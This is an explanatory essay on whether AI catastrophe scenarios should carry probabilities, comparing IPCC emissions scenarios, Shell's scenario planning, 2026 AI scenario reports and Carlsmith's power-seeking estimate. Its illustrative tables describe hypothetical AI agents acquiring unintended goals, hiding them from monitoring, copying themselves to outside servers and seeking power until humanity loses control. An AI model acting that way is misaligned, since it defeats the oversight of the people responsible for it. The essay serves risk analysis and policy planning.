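# Should AI risk scenarios carry probabilities? The debate, and what climate scenarios and intelligence estimates show

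## Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities: the terms of the dispute

Governments, companies and research groups that plan for catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) work largely from written accounts of how one might happen. Some of these accounts give a probability. Others describe a future as plausible without saying how likely it is. Researchers disagree about which form is more useful to readers, and the disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a ministry receives an account of *loss of control*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control very costly or impossible to regain. The ministry must also plan for floods, pandemics and power cuts from the same budget, and the dispute is over whether the account should tell it how likely loss of control is.

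Climate scientists have long faced this question. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, set out forty paths for greenhouse-gas emissions in *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) and assigned no likelihood to any of them. Scientists have argued over that choice ever since. Intelligence agencies have also dealt with the question, since they warn of attacks in words such as "likely" and "remote".

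### The basic terms

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, based on stated assumptions. The IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of its sixth assessment, adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". For example, an AI scenario might describe a future in which AI agents do most of the research at one company by 2030 and pursue a goal that nobody intended, and the staff notice too late.

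A *forecast* states what will happen, or how probable it is, all things considered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. To give such a date, a respondent has to take into account everything they expect about money, chips, law and war.

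A *projection* states what would follow if a given scenario's assumptions held. The JRC's *Climate projection*, a definition page from the European Commission's research centre, reproduces the IPCC's wording that those assumptions "may or may not be realized". For example, if the computing power behind the largest AI model doubles every year from 2026, the largest model of 2030 will use sixteen times as much as that of 2026. This projection stays true even if the doubling stops before 2030, whereas a forecast of sixteenfold growth would then be wrong.

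*Plausible* causes more confusion. In its loosest use, it means that someone judges a future possible enough to consider, with no number attached, but authors apply quite different tests. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* based its claim of plausibility on a review of published scenarios, runs with several models, and expert and government review. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that experiments lend the risk some support but have serious weaknesses as evidence. It states that the label is not a probability. By contrast, in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges score harm scenarios for plausibility from 1 to 5, and the instructions equate the score with likelihood by 2029. An official could easily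 take "weakly plausible" for a 2.0 on that scale, which stands for "low plausibility", and so misread a remark about the quality of experiments as a statement that the harm is improbable.

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate the chance of one, so any number given for it is a *subjective probability*, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person or group expects something, given their evidence. An analyst who gives loss of control by 2040 a probability of 0.05 expects it about as strongly as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of twenty. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) notes that analysts have developed systematic procedures for eliciting such probabilities from experts where data cannot supply them.

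*Confidence* is a judgment of how good the evidence behind an estimate is. Two panels might both put loss of control at 5%, but an estimate based on years of experiments deserves more confidence than one based on an afternoon's conversation. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* that if a finding is likely, its opposite is unlikely, whereas low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite. The finding is still the best statement available, but the knowledge behind it could change. The IPCC's guidance for its 2001 assessment equated "very low confidence" with a probability of 0 to 5%, and its 2010 guidance then set up separate scales for confidence and probability.

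Finally, *deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. AI risk arguably meets this definition on all three. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They may disagree about whether training an AI removes unwanted goals, how likely that training is to fail, and how much delay in useful technology a given reduction in risk is worth. A published probability does not necessarily end deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues imagine scientists who estimate the probability of an extreme storm in a river basin at between 0 and 5%, when flood managers would act very differently at 1% than at 5%.

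### What a probability on a scenario refers to

Putting a number on a scenario is difficult because it isn't obvious what the number describes. For example, an invented story might have five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| A company hands most of its AI research to AI agents | 70% | 70% |
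| The agents acquire a goal that nobody intended | 70% | 49% |
| The agents hide this goal from the company's monitoring | 70% | 34% |
| The agents copy themselves to outside servers | 70% | 24% |
| Governments fail to shut the copies down | 70% | 17% |

Every step is more likely than not, and yet the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The multiplication works because each 70% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds:

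P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1 to 4)

If someone had estimated each of the five steps at 70% without regard to the others, the product would be correct only if the steps were independent. Otherwise the chance of all five happening could be anywhere from 0 to 70%, depending on how the steps are correlated.

Adding detail lowers the probability quickly. If the author adds that the copying takes place in March 2031, and that month is one of sixty equally likely ones, the 17% drops below 0.3%. Names, places and quoted conversations would lower it further. Every exact storyline therefore has a probability near zero, including the one that comes true, so a tiny probability for one of them is not reassuring.

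To be useful, a probability has to cover something broader than one story, such as all futures in which people lose control of AI systems by 2040, by any route. If there were four other routes to that outcome, each with a 5% chance and none overlapping with another or with the five-step story, the total probability would be about 37%. The original story's 17% is therefore a lower bound on the total but a poor estimate of it.

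How the class is defined then matters a great deal. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. The informal term *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, has the same weakness, because two people who both say "10%" may have different catastrophes and deadlines in mind.

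Analysts can also assign a probability to a range of values. Lempert and colleagues described in 2004 how analysts had done this for emissions. Some counted how often the results of different emissions models fell within a given range. Others assigned subjective probabilities to a model's main inputs and used the model to calculate the distribution of its outputs. Both methods give probabilities for ranges of emissions without requiring a probability for any storyline. An AI equivalent would be the probability that, at the end of 2028, the best agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person between one and six months.

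A probability can also apply within a scenario, to a result given the scenario's assumptions. Climate scientists routinely take an emission path as given and state a likely range for the warming it would cause. Chen, Rojas and colleagues defend treating emissions and warming differently in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science. They argue that uncertainty about the climate's response comes from limits in the understanding and predictability of a physical system, while future emissions depend largely on what people choose. A report can therefore leave its scenarios unweighted and still contain many probabilities. An AI report on the same plan would not estimate how likely companies are to hand research over to agents, but would estimate how often existing monitoring would miss sabotage if they did.

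Probabilities can also be used without making any claim about the world. In their 2004 essay, Lempert and colleagues distinguish factual statements, such as that one value of a climate parameter is less likely than another, from probabilities that serve only as a framework for summarising an analysis. For example, an analyst might find that an expensive shutdown system is worth building whenever the chance of loss of control exceeds 2%. The 2% is the threshold at which the decision changes, and the analyst has not said whether the actual chance is above or below it. Much confusion in the AI debate could come from readers who mistake this second kind of probability for a factual claim.

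### The climate scenarios

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Volunteer scientists review the published literature for it in cycles of five to seven years. Its three working groups cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Governments approve the summaries line by line.

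Scenarios entered this process because climate models need future emissions as an input. The teams that supply the scenarios run *integrated assessment models*, which represent how economies, energy systems, land use and the environment affect one another. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a volume on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how responsibility for this work shifted. The IPCC at first produced its own scenarios, four for its 1990 report and six more in 1992. In 2006 it left the task to the research community and took the role of "catalyst", although many of the same people continued the work.

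The argument over likelihoods started with the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, which a team of more than fifty people from eighteen countries delivered in 2000. The IPCC's member governments had asked for new scenarios in 1996. The team began with four storylines, which differ in whether the world becomes more global or more regional and whether it puts the economy or the environment first. One storyline has rapid economic growth and a population that peaks in mid-century and falls towards 7 billion by 2100. Another has self-reliant regions, slower technical change and 15 billion people by 2100. Six modelling groups then turned the storylines into forty scenarios with figures for energy use, land use and emissions. Because several groups modelled the same storyline, readers could see how much of the spread in results came from the models and how much from the assumptions about society.

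The IPCC presented its forty emissions scenarios as "equally sound" and gave none a probability. It chose a few as illustrations, but warned that these "markers" were no more or less likely than the rest. In its guidance for users, the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* adds that there is no "best-guess" scenario and that the spread of the forty does not represent likelihood. If thirty of the forty had ended the century with higher emissions than today's, for example, that would have reflected which scenarios the modellers chose to run, not a 75% chance of higher emissions.

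Probabilities for the forty scenarios would in any case have addressed a narrower question than most readers had. Dividing 100% among scenarios requires a set that covers every possibility, with each scenario standing for a range of similar futures. This set deliberately left some possibilities out. Its mandate excluded any new policy aimed at the climate, and the team omitted the outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature. The probabilities would therefore have applied only to a world without new climate policy or such surprises. To estimate the odds of the actual future, someone would also have had to put a probability on what governments would do.

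For the fifth assessment, of 2013 and 2014, researchers selected four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from the published literature and named them after the approximate extra heating each implies for 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. The sixth assessment added the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines of social development without climate policy. ScenarioMIP, the group that designs the common emission scenarios for the world's climate models, paired these storylines with heating levels to form scenarios such as SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5. Chen and colleagues followed the rule of 2000 and generally attached no likelihood to the scenarios, but they report in the same chapter that the likelihood of the highest, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, "is considered low".

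### Three formats and three positions on AI risk

Writers on AI risk use much the same range of formats. Some publish *unweighted scenarios*, which don't state how likely each one is. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes as exploring possible worlds, comes close to this. Others use graded words, as Uuk and colleagues do with their scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible". Others want numbers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance and risk analysts then estimate the probability and losses of each, with every round informing the next.

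Three positions underlie these formats. Defenders of unweighted scenarios hold that no one can justify the numbers and that planners can prepare without them. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging instead of debating precise probabilities, much as a defence ministry plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Defenders of numbers reply that a decision to prepare already implies some view of likelihood, and that experts should state that view openly rather than leave officials to supply their own. A middle group would publish something coarser than a point estimate, such as a grade for the evidence or a band of likelihood, or would give probabilities only on stated conditions. Some people hold more than one of these positions. Sarma and colleagues also ask forecasters to estimate how AI timelines would change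 under different investment or diplomatic choices, arguing that an official can learn little from a bare 20% about whether any particular action would change it.

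## The case for scenarios without probabilities

In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked experts to assign probabilities to the IPCC's forty emissions scenarios, arguing that decision-makers would otherwise make up their own. Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. Their paper, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

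Their argument starts from a difference between the natural and the social sciences. A physicist can repeat an experiment a thousand times and count how often each result occurs, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often world population reaches 15 billion, so the odds of that storyline can't be calculated from frequencies. Human choice is also hard to predict because people act on the information they receive. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities*, call such behaviour largely intractable for prediction.

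Nakicenovic developed the point in the 2004 essay with Robert Lempert and others. They accept a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the planet warms as carbon dioxide rises, because scientists can derive one by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. They are more doubtful about assigning probabilities to the social and technological causes of emissions, which affect one another and change over time. Decision-makers have good reason to expect the twenty-first century to differ from the twentieth in important ways, just as the twentieth differed from the nineteenth. Lempert and colleagues therefore warn that it could be imprudent to base policy on any specific distribution of future emissions.

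Another objection is that a list of scenarios may omit futures nobody has thought of. The IPCC wrote in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* that omissions due to lack of knowledge cannot, in principle, be quantified. Planners at the oil company Shell, who avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s, similarly objected that probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes. An analyst can add a category called "something else", but has little evidence for its probability. If that category deserves 30% and the analyst gives it 5%, the listed scenarios together receive 95% when they should receive 70%.

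The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) presented both Schneider's view and the reply to it, and called assigning probabilities to possible futures "a matter of considerable debate".

### Shell and the purpose of scenarios

Shell's case against probabilities had more to do with the purpose of scenarios. Its scenario method came from Herman Kahn, who wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009), Kahn wanted to show the US Air Force how many outcomes were possible and had no use for probabilities. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, adapted the method for the company. He left probabilities out because they made scenarios look too much like forecasts.

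In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. He says forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's, which works until a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete. He cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% the next year, when it actually shrank by 1.8%. He thinks a good set of scenarios should change a manager's "mental model", the assumptions about the world that the manager uses to decide what to do.

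Millett, who favours probabilities in many settings, lists the reasons that Wack's successors have given against them. Probabilities draw attention to the most likely scenario, though an unlikely one may pose the greatest threat. They also suggest more precision than the planners have. Teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are, so arguing over percentages can spoil an exercise meant to unite them. Some planners also tell managers to consider all the scenarios equally likely. Taken literally, this means that four scenarios covering every possibility would each have a 25% chance, which is as bold a claim as any forecast. The instruction makes better sense as advice to prepare for each scenario.

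Wack's own practice was less strict than this doctrine. He used likelihood, and even a percentage, to discredit the future that managers found comfortable. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose sharply. In the other, enough oil reached the market, as many managers assumed it would. The first miracle in the second family's "three miracles" scenario was a run of oil discoveries. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province, but thought the chance of finding them in all the provinces at once was very small. (With four provinces and independent odds, for example, it would be below 1%.) Wack reports that the improbability of this scenario forced managers to realise how disruptive the coming change would be. He also describes the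 supply-disruption family as the most likely outcome.

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had assumed. Shell's managers had heard the warning, but Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on it. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that many organisations still fail to apply the lessons of scenarios to their decisions.

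Shell's history shows that scenarios can unsettle at least some managers' assumptions. It is weak evidence that probabilities would have hindered this, since Wack does not compare his scenarios with versions that included them. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) surveys the history of both terms and concludes that planners should stop treating them as an either/or choice and try a wider set of combinations.

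### ScenarioMIP and "non-negligible likelihood"

Climate modellers still publish their common scenarios without probabilities. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven that climate models will run for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Both lead authors were already involved in the dispute in 2006, when they and Grübler published a letter in *Nature*, *Avoiding hazards of best-guess climate scenarios*.

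Their reason is more modest than the one from 2001. They acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions and that these can be valuable, but say that such projections depend on methods and subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. The team therefore gives no probabilities and requires only that every scenario be plausible.

Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one covering a range of outcomes with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They set no numerical threshold, but count a scenario as implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the exercise's purposes.

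This definition does reintroduce probability, because calling a scenario plausible implies that its probability exceeds some cut-off, even if the cut-off is unstated. The team judges that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends, so every scenario in the new set has lower emissions. The team also expects people to consider the scenarios at the edges of the new set less likely than those in the middle, because it designed the highest to be "as high as plausible" and the lowest to be as low as plausible. A reader can therefore rank the middle of the range above the edges, and the edges above SSP5-8.5, but cannot tell how much their probabilities differ. If the cut-off were 1%, the highest scenario might have a probability of 2% or 15%, and a city deciding how high to build a sea wall could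 well choose differently in the two cases.

The judgment is also conditional. All seven scenarios assume that climate change does not affect the societies that produce the emissions, because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate those effects. Any likelihood the team has in mind for the highest scenario therefore applies only to a world without climate damage. The team notes that this assumption matters most for the scenarios with the most warming.

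The team mentions one way to define plausibility without probability, which is that a scenario should have a causal path to its outcome that fits current scientific understanding. On its own, this test would admit many scenarios. The trends that the team cites against SSP5-8.5 make that future less likely but don't show that no causal path leads to it. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* takes a more thorough alternative from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. The probabilities of rival outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, but several rival outcomes can all carry zero surprise, so a planner with four scenarios can add a fifth without lowering the ratings of the others. This gives plausibility a meaning separate from probability, but ScenarioMIP did not adopt it, since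 its definition of plausibility refers to likelihood.

ScenarioMIP's position is still consistent. Researchers can agree that one future is too unlikely to be worth modelling while disagreeing about whether another has a 5% or a 25% chance. The team declines to give precise probabilities and leaves the likelihood of the finished scenarios to further research. But it cannot claim to have avoided likelihood altogether, and critics can fairly ask roughly how unlikely a future must be for the team to exclude it.

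### AI scenarios for 2030

Several AI scenario reports from 2026 follow a similar pattern. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four ways the most advanced AI could develop.

| Trajectory | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and review |
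| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people checking important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take people a month, with only high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals that the systems can revise |

In their chapter on which futures are plausible, Hobbs and colleagues write that the uncertainties make it "difficult to accurately forecast or assign likelihoods" to the four scenarios. The experts they consulted outlined levels of performance for 2030 that matched the two middle trajectories, in which progress slows or continues, but all of them considered a wide range of scenarios plausible. Some thought progress could accelerate, or even reach superintelligence, by 2030, and some thought it could halt. Others doubted that AI would match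 human capabilities even over several decades. The experts had low confidence in their predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four.

The chapter thus gives some indication of likelihood, since the experts' expectations fell in the middle of the range. Turning this into percentages would be a mistake, because the team interviewed only nine experts and, judging by its published questions, asked what performance they expected and when, but not how probable it was. Still, an official would want to know that the experts did not expect either extreme, and the executive summary leaves this out. It mentions only that the experts agreed that no scenario could be discounted and that they were very uncertain. According to the OECD, the paper also contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety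 Report 2026*, whose writing team had advised on the paper.

In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*. They range from "Slow Burn", in which AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems with unintended goals pose severe risks. The office states that estimates of likelihood are outside the report's scope. It explains that scenarios help policymakers with deep uncertainty, which, unlike risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculated probabilities.

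The way the office built its scenarios provides a better reason to omit probabilities. For the original 2023 version, its staff identified five uncertain factors, such as AI capability and geopolitics, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which produced 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left thirteen, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adapts that set. Because the experts voted for variety, the share of scenarios that turn out badly doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. The same is true of the IPCC's forty scenarios. The office also expects the real future to combine elements of each scenario, so it makes no sense to divide 100% among them.

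Even so, the office makes forecasts. Its key findings are that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. None of its three technological trajectories includes a stall, although the OECD paper had included one four months earlier. Leaving out a stall is also a judgment about likelihood, and the office may have had good grounds for it. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of software tasks that the most advanced models complete on their own about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If such data can help to rule out a stall, more data can reduce deep uncertainty after all.

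Sarma and colleagues at RAND would plan for AI as a defence ministry plans for a war over Taiwan. They want officials to treat even explicit forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. On this view, a forecast that AI could do most economically valuable work by 2029 gives a ministry reason to write a plan for 2029, whether the chance is 10% or 40%. The ministry would also choose observable triggers for revising its assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. Sarma and colleagues still find a predictive signal in trends in computing power, capital investment and the regular improvement of models with scale, and they recommend spending more on forecasting.

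### What each argument needs to be true

These authors make four arguments, about purpose, method, false certainty and breadth of preparation, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

One argument against probabilities is that scenarios exist to challenge assumptions, and probabilities would interfere with that. This argument depends on readers using scenarios mainly to question their plans, and not also to decide how to divide up money. It holds for a workshop, but is less convincing for the UK scenarios, which the Government Office for Science wants departments to use as a shared baseline for long-term planning. A department that adopts the baseline must still decide how much to spend on preparing for the Take-Off scenario. The argument also depends on numbers discouraging thought, but the improbability of Wack's three miracles encouraged Shell's managers to think.

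The argument from method is that nobody has a sound way to produce the numbers. The lack of repeated trials is not enough to show this, because a subjective probability does not have to be based on a frequency. Defenders have to show that experts' numbers are so unreliable, or depend so heavily on the choice of method, that readers learn more from a coarse label such as "plausible". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines against estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The argument is weaker for the near-term trends in which Sarma and colleagues see a predictive signal. It could therefore justify withholding odds on an AI takeover by 2040, but not on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete in 2028.

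Another argument against probabilities is that they can make readers too certain. When two climate researchers urged the IPCC in 2020 to assign probabilities to its emission scenarios, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied that year, in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers a "false sense of certainty". The error would be especially damaging for works such as flood defences, which take a long time to plan and can stand for more than fifty years. In their 2004 essay, Lempert and colleagues call this error the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. People treat a number that represents an abstract idea as if it were a fact about the world. Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers will most trust the expert probabilities that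 suit their own values and priorities.

This argument holds only if readers trust numbers too much even when they are given as a range with a statement of confidence, and if readers misread scenarios without probabilities less badly. Both are empirical claims, and Lawrence and colleagues' letter offers no evidence on the comparison. They object to a single set of probabilities rather than to all judgments of likelihood, since they readily state that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios. An assessment that published several competing sets of probabilities would avoid much of their criticism.

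One argument for omitting probabilities is that governments can prepare for many futures at once, so they need probabilities less. Lawrence and colleagues recommend looking for responses that work across a wide range of scenarios, along with early steps that leave room to change course later. Sarma and colleagues add that, in their experience, plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that are also useful in easier ones. The argument depends on the scenarios covering a wide enough range. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns that people who reason from scenarios can overlook relevant possibilities as well as put unjustified numbers on uncertainty, so leaving out the numbers does not by itself make a set of scenarios broad. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their four trajectories do not cover every plausible path.

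It also requires precautions that are useful in most scenarios and cheap enough to take in all of them. A small team that investigates AI incidents would probably be worth its cost on any of the OECD's four trajectories. An expensive system for shutting down rogue AI agents would be worth far more if progress accelerated than if it stalled, and money spent on it could not go to flood defences. Lempert and colleagues concede that starting from probabilities is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. A ministry with a single budget may well be in that position for its largest purchases, even if it can take many cheaper precautions without knowing the odds.

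## The case for putting numbers on scenarios

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), Schneider called for odds on the IPCC's scenarios on the grounds that experts would estimate them better than users would. If experts give no odds, users will supply their own, much as the CIA analyst Sherman Kent had found that readers put their own odds on vague words. An energy economist's odds for emissions in 2100 may be poor, but they should still be better than those of a finance official who has read only the summary.

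The IPCC itself accepted something close to this elsewhere in its 2001 assessment. *Building Experience with Subjective Methods* describes "science for policy" as different from science, because policymakers need expert judgments at a particular time, even quite subjective ones. It recommends that authors state their approach openly, so that readers don't confuse a subjective judgment with a well-established finding.

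### Hidden weights

Schneider also pointed out that readers can assign odds to scenarios without noticing. Future warming depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, so combining a set of emission scenarios with a range of sensitivities gives a range of temperatures. Readers may then be tempted to count how many of the results are dangerous. In an invented example with three emission scenarios and three sensitivities, the odds of each sensitivity are assumed to be known, and warming above 3.5°C counts as dangerous.

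| Emissions | Warming at low sensitivity (25%) | Warming at middle sensitivity (50%) | Warming at high sensitivity (25%) | Chance of exceeding 3.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4°C | 2.0°C | 2.8°C | 0% |
| Medium | 2.0°C | 2.9°C | 4.0°C | 25% |
| High | 2.8°C | 4.0°C | 5.6°C | 75% |

A reader who averages the last column gets a 33% chance of dangerous warming, which implicitly gives each emission scenario a probability of one third. If low emissions get a weight of 60% and the other two scenarios get 20% each, the chance is 20%. If high emissions get the 60% instead, it is 50%. The simple average also depends on how many scenarios the table includes. Adding a second high-emission scenario with the same temperatures would raise it from 33% to 44%, though nothing about the world would have changed.

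Defenders of unweighted scenarios can answer that the authors should publish only the last column. Schneider did much the same a few years later. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) took several paths for greenhouse-gas concentrations, combined each with published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, and calculated the odds of crossing various thresholds for danger. It found that a path that overshoots its final concentration and then comes back down can be significantly more likely to cross a threshold than one that approaches the same level from below. A government choosing between those two paths can use this result without knowing how likely either path is. Schneider and Mastrandrea asked readers to take the method seriously but not the figures literally, because their climate model was very simple.

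Odds of this kind are less useful to someone who has no control over emissions. A port authority deciding how high to build a wall has to prepare for whatever the rest of the world emits, so it needs the overall chance, and somebody has to assign a probability to each emissions scenario to calculate it.

### Deriving odds for emission scenarios

Investors are in the same position as the port. In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, a report from the EDHEC business school's climate institute, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) argue that investors cannot value an asset without probabilities, because its price is the average of its possible future earnings, weighted by their probabilities and discounted for time. Suppose a coastal hotel is worth €100 million if warming is slow and €40 million if it is fast. At even odds it is worth €70 million, and at nine to one in favour of slow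 warming, €94 million. Financial scenarios often come without probabilities too, but their users can judge them against decades or even centuries of market data. Climate change has no such record, so Rebonato and colleagues think investors need more help judging climate scenarios.

Their main difficulty is estimating how hard governments will try to cut emissions. They start from 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of emissions and hence the tax that economists would recommend. They remove or give less weight to estimates that no government could implement, the highest of which implies a carbon tax far larger than the world economy. The remaining estimates average about $157 per tonne of carbon, but they put the actual world price at $50 to $70, after a generous allowance for wider coverage. They shift the whole distribution down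 to match the actual price, assuming that politicians will continue to disregard economists' advice about as much as they have for forty years. Finally, they convert each carbon price into a speed of emission cuts and run an economic and climate model at twenty points along the distribution.

Their other method doesn't use the economists' recommendations. It uses maximum entropy, a technique for choosing the probability distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond the actual carbon price and an upper limit on what the world could pay. Both methods put the chance of keeping warming in 2100 to 1.5°C at no more than a few per cent, and the chance of it exceeding 3°C at roughly 40%.

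Rebonato and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the approach is robust, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods use the same average carbon price and the same model. If governments start to charge much more for carbon, both methods will be wrong.

Rebonato and colleagues then assign probabilities to seven scenarios sold by the forecasting company Oxford Economics. "Climate Catastrophe", in which governments make little or no effort to cut emissions, gets 57.5%, "Climate Distress" gets 35%, and the two net-zero scenarios get 1% each. They chose these weights so that the weighted average of the seven scenarios would reproduce the output, emissions and temperatures in their own model. An investor can use the weights to average over this particular set, but 57.5% is not the chance that governments will do next to nothing, because the set includes almost nothing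 between weak and very ambitious policies. The weak-policy scenarios therefore also have to represent intermediate policies. Rebonato and colleagues say that including intermediate scenarios would have taken some of the probability away from the two worst ones.

Huard and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, began with the concentration pathways that climate models already use, and took from those models the carbon dioxide emissions that would produce each one. They then compared these with the emissions in probabilistic runs of four integrated assessment models. A pathway is relatively likely if many of the runs come close to it. SSP5-8.5 was unlikely for the second half of the century, but no pathway was clearly the most likely across the runs. They caution that they had few runs and that the modellers had not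 designed them to be compared with one another.

Researchers can also ask experts how likely each scenario is, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues did in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019). Detlef van Vuuren was a co-author, though his ScenarioMIP team gives no probabilities for its new scenarios. Huard's results are consistent with both giving probabilities and withholding them, since they count against the most extreme pathway but don't settle which of the others are more likely.

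### Carlsmith's six steps

Nobody has thousands of model runs of an AI takeover, so an estimate of its probability has to rest on judgment. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

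| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
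| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause very great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first circulated the estimate of about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still instructive because other people can substitute their own estimates. A reader who now considers the first step certain can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if nothing else changes. A reader who is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about building safe systems can double the third estimate to 80% and get about 10%.

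The table also shows which disagreements matter. Settling whether losing all power would count as an existential catastrophe, for example, could add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the total.

The product of the six estimates covers only one route, and each estimate is still a judgment. Splitting one guess into six makes the reasoning visible but doesn't guarantee a better answer, especially if the author makes the same mistake at several steps.

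### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark said that companies building superintelligence must calculate "the probability that we will lose control over it", according to the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. He did not think it was enough for them to say they felt good about it. PC Gamer reported that his own similar calculations had put the danger from such a system at 90%, and that he hoped a standard method shared by several companies would create the political pressure for them to act.

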